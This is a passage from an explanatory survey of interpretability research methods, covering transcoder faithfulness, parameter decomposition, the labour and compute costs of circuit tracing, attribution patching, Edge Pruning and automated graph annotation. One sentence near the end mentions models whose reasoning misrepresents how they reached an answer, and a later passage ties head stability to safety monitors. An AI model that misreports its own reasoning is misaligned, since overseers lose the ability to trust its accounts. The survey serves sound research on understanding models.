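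Some of the features found do something like the known job. The strongest feature for the answer "18" is active in ordinary text just before the later of several dates, including one written in Roman numerals. But in the experiment it mostly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after a war that began in 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 1711, so it looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. One of the more influential features had the opposite effect and promoted small numbers.

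Some features had no clear counterpart in the earlier account. One promoted even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it was active between the halves of contrasting pairs, such as at "and" in "pros and cons", so Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites.

The features are therefore relevant and often interpretable, but they are messier than the neurons. Goodfire suggests that choosing features from a single prompt included distractors that averaging over many prompts would remove. It also cautions that logit contributions, which it calculated for each feature in isolation, may not suit CLT features, because these write to many layers. Goodfire did not test the features by intervening on them, so the study does not show whether the CLT or the earlier account is closer to how GPT-2 small works. The CLT was more convenient, however, because it found these features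 without the laborious experiments of the original study.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have since brought together researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind to replicate and extend the work on attribution graphs.

### A transcoder that gives the right output for the wrong reason

GPT-2 small's true mechanism is uncertain, but researchers can know a toy model's mechanism exactly. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. The network needs two neurons per number, one that passes on positive values and one that passes on negative values with the sign reversed. A transcoder trained to imitate this network learned almost exactly these two features for each number.

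He then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, many times in the training data. Once it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that is active for this input and writes out its answer in one step. The original network has no such mechanism.

The sparsity penalty favours memorising the repeated input. To handle that input faithfully, the transcoder needs three active features, one for each 1. A single memorised feature produces the same output, so it lowers the penalty with no loss of accuracy. Olah found that the effect depends on the product of how often the input repeats and how heavily training penalises active features.

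A simplified version with invented numbers shows the error. Suppose the memorised feature's activation is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2, or zero if that is negative, and that the feature adds its activation to each of the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), the activation is 1 and the outputs are (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If *x*₃ falls to 0.9, the real network outputs (1, 1, 0.9), but the memorised feature's activation also falls to 0.9, so the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A graph for this input would have an edge from *x*₃ to the first output, although *x*₃ does not affect that output in the real network.

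The transcoder has no error on the repeated input, so the graph would have perfect completeness and replacement scores, and only an intervention would reveal the mistake.

Olah argues that the mechanisms of real transcoders may not differ much from the model's, because each transcoder has to predict the model's true state after a single non-linear step. He compares this to two sorting algorithms that must have the same contents in memory after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) loosen this restriction. If a model's first MLP detects that two words occur together and its second MLP uses that result to produce an answer, a single CLT feature in the first layer could detect the pair and write both the result and the answer. The CLT would still match the output of each MLP, but the graph would show one step where the model takes two.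 The version with one feature is also sparser, so training may favour it.

A possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian, its table of derivatives, as well as its output. In the example with invented numbers, the real network's Jacobian has a 1 wherever an output depends on the corresponding input and 0 elsewhere, while the memorised feature fills the whole three-by-three block with 1s. Penalising the difference removed the memorised feature in Olah's toy model but slightly distorted some ordinary features. He estimates the penalty with random vectors because comparing full Jacobians would take an enormous amount of compute. He also warns that a transcoder could learn to reduce the penalty without matching the MLP's computation, and that a perfect match may be undesirable in real models, where superposition blurs the Jacobian.

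Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to treat it with low confidence. It shows that a transcoder can be accurate and interpretable yet wrong about the mechanism, but not how often this happens in Haiku. Language models themselves memorise some training data, so a transcoder feature that responds to one familiar passage might be faithful.

### Decomposing the parameters instead

Some critics want to replace transcoders altogether. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, several of whom work at Goodfire, argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that the faithfulness of activation-based methods is not yet fully satisfactory. They also object that a transcoder is a different kind of function from the network it imitates. Its features do not correspond to particular parameters, so they are hard to use for editing a model precisely or predicting its behaviour on unfamiliar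 text.

An alternative method splits the model's weight matrices into many simple pieces that add up to the original. For each input, training identifies the few pieces the model needs. It then removes the others, wholly or partly, in whatever combination changes the output most, and adjusts the pieces until the output is preserved. If the explanation leaves out something the model relies on, this search is likely to find it. Tests of attribution graphs are narrower because they change one feature or one group at a time.

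On a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the researchers report that the method traded off sparsity and accuracy better than cross-layer or per-layer transcoders did. Its pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features and less prone to splitting one concept into many. The method also works on attention layers, where it found pieces that span several heads. The researchers used it to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

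The evidence comes from a model about a thousandth the size of Chinchilla 70B. One advantage of transcoders is that they have already produced testable findings on a commercial model. Ameisen and colleagues expected better methods to replace them. In the meantime, they suggest training transcoders directly for faithfulness, and Olah's Jacobian penalty would be one way to do that.

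## Human effort, computing cost and automation

The published figures are scattered and rarely measure the same thing, but they suggest that people's time, more than computing, limits how many circuits researchers can analyse in large models.

### Hours of human work

Nanda, a co-author of the Chinchilla study, called the work a "many month manual slog". Running the methods on a 70-billion-parameter model was also "a massive infra pain", though nothing fundamentally broke at that scale. The team published no figure for staff hours, so it is unclear how the months were split between software, the search for the 45 output nodes and the study of the correct letter heads.

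Anthropic reports that understanding the circuits in one attribution graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their attempts. If every attempt took three hours, each success would require about twelve hours, though researchers may abandon a hopeless graph sooner.

Longer texts are harder to analyse. If labour grew in proportion to length, a 3,000-word chain of reasoning would take about 300 hours, compared with about 3 hours for a 30-word prompt, but nobody has measured how labour grows with length. Anthropic says that analysing texts this long will require better methods and better ways of making sense of the results, perhaps with help from AI.

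Researchers spend much of their time reading features and grouping them into supernodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* estimates that this step takes one to two researcher-hours per fully annotated graph. People annotated 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B by hand, grouping an average of 34 features per graph into six or seven supernodes.

Neither estimate covers a whole study, which also requires choosing prompts, designing interventions and fixing wrong labels. Anthropic has published no total for the ten Haiku cases or for its much longer investigation of line lengths.

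### Computing costs

Once the transcoders are trained, an attribution graph takes little time to compute. Hanna and Ameisen report that a graph took seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. They reduced the computation by tracing the inputs of only the 7,500 most influential features on each prompt.

Their experiments take about one day on a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU (the type of processor that runs most AI models) with about 140 gigabytes of memory. They also run on a GPU with 40 gigabytes, but much more slowly. The models, transcoders and graphs need about 3 terabytes of disk space. These figures exclude training the transcoders, which came from an earlier release.

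Training takes much more computation, especially for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source library for training CLTs. They trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each of the model's 16 layers, on 300 million tokens of text. Training took 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has about 20 billion parameters, compared with about 1.2 billion in Llama-3.2-1B, the model it imitates. Its features write to their own layer and every later one, so it needs 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 sets of decoder vectors, each with 65,536 vectors of 2,048 numbers. The encoders make up the rest of the parameters.

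The size of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grows quickly with the number of layers in the model. A CLT for Gemma 3 27B with 256,000 features per layer would need 1,953 sets of decoder vectors, with about 2.7 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as the model.

Saving the model's activations to disk and reusing them speeds up training but takes a lot of storage, about 20 terabytes for Llama-3.2-1B. Draye and colleagues reduced this to about 4 terabytes by rounding the numbers and compressing the files, but the rounding introduced an error of 12.5%. They also split the features across GPUs so that no single GPU has to hold the whole CLT. They still list the resources that CLTs require among the main limits of the approach.

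The largest open models are difficult even to run. Llama-3.1-405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, far more than one GPU can hold. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an academic service in the United States, runs very large models on shared hardware. Researchers write an intervention on their own computer, and NDIF carries it out on the remote model and returns the requested activations. Researchers therefore don't need their own hardware to run the model, but a full patching sweep still takes just as many runs.

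### Estimating every patch at once

Patching Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and MLPs at 100 positions takes 520,000 runs. At one run per second, this takes six days for a single pair of prompts. Patching each MLP neuron separately would raise the number to about 262 million runs, which would take more than eight years.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, tested and improved it at Google DeepMind. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, saving all the activations. A backward pass on the clean prompt then gives the gradient, which shows how fast the result *L* changes as each activation changes. *L* might be the negative log probability of the correct answer. For a component with activation *n*, the estimated effect of patching is

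effect ≈ (*n*_corrupted − *n*_clean) · ∂*L*/∂*n*

If a neuron's activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and *L* rises by 0.1 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect is (5 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.3. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the model, so two forward passes and one backward pass produce estimates for all components at all positions.

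The formula assumes that *L* changes at a constant rate from the clean activation to the corrupted one. Kramár and colleagues identify two situations where this assumption makes the method miss important components.

When a head's attention is saturated, meaning nearly all of it goes to one token, a small change in the scores has almost no effect, but a large change can move the attention elsewhere. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and scores the first 8 points higher. Softmax gives the first token 99.97% of the attention. If patching its key lowers its score by 10 points, its share falls to 12%, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only about 0.3 percentage points.

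The remedy is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computing than two forward passes.

A component's direct and indirect effects may nearly cancel, so a small error in either can cause a large relative error in the total. For example, if the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10. If the gradient estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which makes the component look a tenth as important as it is.

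Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. The absolute values of the estimates are then added up and divided by the number of layers minus one. In a four-layer version of the example, suppose the component is in layer 1 and its indirect effect passes through layer 3. Blocking layer 1 gives 0, blocking layer 3 leaves the direct effect of 1.00, and blocking layer 2 or 4 gives 0.01. The final score is 1.02 / 3 = 0.34.

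That is higher than the true effect of 0.10, but the researchers then actually patch the highest-scoring components in order, so an overestimate adds only one extra run. An underestimate is worse because they may never get to the component. They call the version with both corrections AtP\*.

| Method | Cost for one pair of 100-token prompts in Chinchilla |
|---|---|
| Patching every head and MLP | 520,000 forward passes |
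| Patching every neuron | About 262 million forward passes |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
| AtP\* | Up to the equivalent of 4 forward passes, and 81 backward passes |

Checking the top 1,000 components would add 1,000 forward passes to either of the last two methods, and the total would still be far below 520,000.

The tests used open Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most influential components with less computing than any alternative, including patching components in groups. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. In the 12B model, most of the improvement for attention components came from the attention correction. GradDrop found a few important neurons that attribution patching had missed, but its benefit shrank when the researchers averaged over many prompts.

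Kramár and colleagues did not run these tests on Chinchilla. Checking the estimates there would take a lot of compute because it requires the sweep that the method avoids. Their less compute-intensive safeguard is to set aside the top components, patch random subsets of the rest, and compare the results with and without each component. This gives a statistical upper limit on the effect of any component the estimates missed.

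Even a perfect estimate would only match activation patching, including any distortion from self-repair. The output is just a ranking of components. In the Chinchilla study, researchers interpreted the 45 nodes after such a ranking.

### Searching for connections

Edge Pruning searches for the connections between components as well as the components themselves. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code that was about 100 times the size of the models earlier automated searches had handled.

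The method gives every connection a mask, *z*, between 0 and 1. If component *j* normally sends the vector *y*_j to component *i*, the latter now receives

*z*_ji *y*_j + (1 − *z*_ji) *ỹ*_j

where *ỹ*_j is what *j* outputs on a corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 leaves the connection intact, and a mask of 0 replaces its signal with the corrupted one. The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks, so that the predictions remain close to the original model's and as few connections as possible stay open. At the end, the researchers round each mask to 0 or 1, and the open connections form the circuit.

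"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compares Edge Pruning with two earlier automated methods on GPT-2 small, using the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. ACDC tests the connections one at a time and drops those that matter little. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. Each method's circuit left out 96.6% of the connections. The divergence in the table measures how far a circuit's predictions are from the full model's, where 0 is a perfect match and 0.69 is the score for choosing randomly between the two names.

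| Method | Time, 200 examples | Divergence | Time, 100,000 examples | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | Not reported | Not reported |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

Edge Pruning takes about as long with 100,000 examples as with 200 because the researchers kept the number of training steps the same. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster on small datasets, but here its circuits performed worse than chance. Attribution patching may therefore be better suited to choosing candidates for further tests than to building a finished circuit. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two tiny transformers that the researchers had compiled from known programs.

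Bhaskar and colleagues studied CodeLlama-13B on logic problems such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True) is", whose answer is "False". They ran one search with the task explained in an instruction and another with three solved examples, to find out whether the model uses the same mechanism for both formats.

| Connections kept | Number | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
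|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Connections in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Two random sets of this size would share less than one connection on average, so an overlap of 653 is strong evidence of a common mechanism. Using only the shared connections loses 21 percentage points on prompts with solved examples, so the model also relies on connections specific to that format.

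Accuracy makes the circuits look more faithful than they are. The instruction circuit's accuracy was within 3 points of the full model's, but the two gave the same answer on only 90% of the problems. On the rest, sometimes only the model was right and sometimes only the circuit was.

Bhaskar and colleagues' search used 32 H100 GPUs, largely because it has to keep every component's output separate instead of adding them all to one residual stream. They examined only a small region of the circuit by hand, formed a conjecture about it, and left a full interpretation to future work. They also warn that a circuit can reproduce a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

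### Annotating attribution graphs automatically

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* automates the reading and grouping of features in graphs of Gemma 2 2B, using GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five passages of text and the words that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features into proposed supernodes, assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and finally merges duplicate groups and removes irrelevant ones.

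A heavily pruned graph of about 80 features costs 3 to 6 cents, and a graph of about 585 features costs around 60 cents.

The researchers used two tests to compare the quality of the automatic supernodes with that of the supernodes in the 15 hand-annotated graphs. In the first, a language model reads a description of a supernode and has to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belongs to it. In the second, the model has to pick the five of ten passages on which a feature in the supernode is active.

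| Grouping | Finds the member feature | Finds the right passages |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The first test favours the automatic method because GPT-5 mini groups features by comparing their descriptions, and the test gives higher scores to groups with similar descriptions. A person might put two features that look different in one supernode because they play the same role on the prompt, which would lower the score. On the second test, which uses text, human and automatic groupings score about the same.

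The other main test used 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The method found a supernode for the intermediate place, such as "Texas", in 97 of them. In two others it missed the relevant features, and in the last one the pruned graph did not contain them. Setting the features in these supernodes to zero made the correct answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely, so the features affect the answer, as they did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

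This task is easy for the method because researchers already knew which intermediate step to expect, and place names are easy to recognise. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. Ameisen and colleagues found that people have similar trouble with addition features when they checked their own labels.

GPT-5 mini also has less information than a person would. It isn't given a feature's layer or position in the prompt, or told which features influence which others. Other groups have tried to use some of this information, for example by clustering neurons by their connections in the graph, or grouping features by their responses to specially written test prompts.

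Cheap annotation makes it possible to search for interesting behaviour without choosing prompts by hand. The researchers annotated the graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, which would cost roughly $50 at about 5 cents each. Doing the same work by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, rated the graphs, and the researchers read the top ten and judged two interesting.

In one example, Gemma continued the text "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the text had not mentioned water, and further sampling produced "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. The features could also just reflect the kind of text in which highways follow a North Fork, and only an intervention could distinguish these explanations. Automation has therefore moved some of the labour from annotation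 to testing.

### Small models or large ones

Researchers disagree about whether studying large models is worth the extra computing and human effort. After the Chinchilla project, Nanda was slightly more confident about work on small models, because the same techniques had worked at both scales and small models give much faster feedback.

Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuit for questions like the Dallas one looks similar in Gemma 2 2B and Claude, which supports studying the smaller model. But they could not study some of the behaviours that matter most for safety, such as reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer, because Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters struggle with such complex tasks. They expect circuit tracing to work on these behaviours once open models become more capable.

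In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, announced a "pragmatic" approach. It would stop trying to reverse engineer models completely, choose problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, and judge its methods by how well they solve concrete tasks. On this view, researchers should choose a model to suit the problem rather than for its size, and should prefer a simple tool that solves the problem to a circuit that does not.

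Anthropic studies its own commercial models. It argues that as AI systems become more capable and take on more important roles, looking inside them could let people check whether the systems share human values. Studying a small model cannot serve that purpose, because a finding about Gemma 2 2B does not establish what Claude does. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers can often study the same problems with other methods, and calls interpretability one of its highest-risk, highest-reward investments.

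Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, disputes the assumption that larger models are harder to analyse and argues that the design of the attention heads matters more. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which many recent models use to save memory, several heads share one set of keys and values. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, each layer has 28 heads but only 4 sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set.

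Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. He disabled heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to remove 80% of a model's ability on a task.

| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Completing sentences about two names | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated random sequence | Cannot do the task, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
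| Recalling facts that the whole family knows | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The Pythia circuits also depended on the difficulty of the facts. Removing 80% of the 6.9B model's accuracy took 93 heads on facts that all three Pythia models knew, but only 4 on the larger set of facts that the 6.9B model knew. The important heads in Qwen2.5 were the same for both sets. Venkatesh considers this stability useful for safety monitoring, because a monitor that tracks a particular head only works if that head behaves consistently.

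The two model families compared differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods as well as in their attention, and Venkatesh says that only matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention could isolate its effect. The counts are also not directly comparable, because disabling one set of keys and values disrupts the six or seven heads that share it in Qwen2.5 but only one head in Pythia. The largest models Venkatesh tested have about 7 billion parameters, so the study cannot show what happens at 70 billion.

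The Qwen2.5 bottleneck may also not be specific to the tasks studied. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the decisive head for both names and facts is in the first attention layer, where it may do general processing that every task needs. If so, disabling it would ruin the output without revealing anything about how the model recalls facts. Venkatesh's controls disabled heads in other layers, so they do not test this possibility. Disabling the same head on unrelated tasks would test it.
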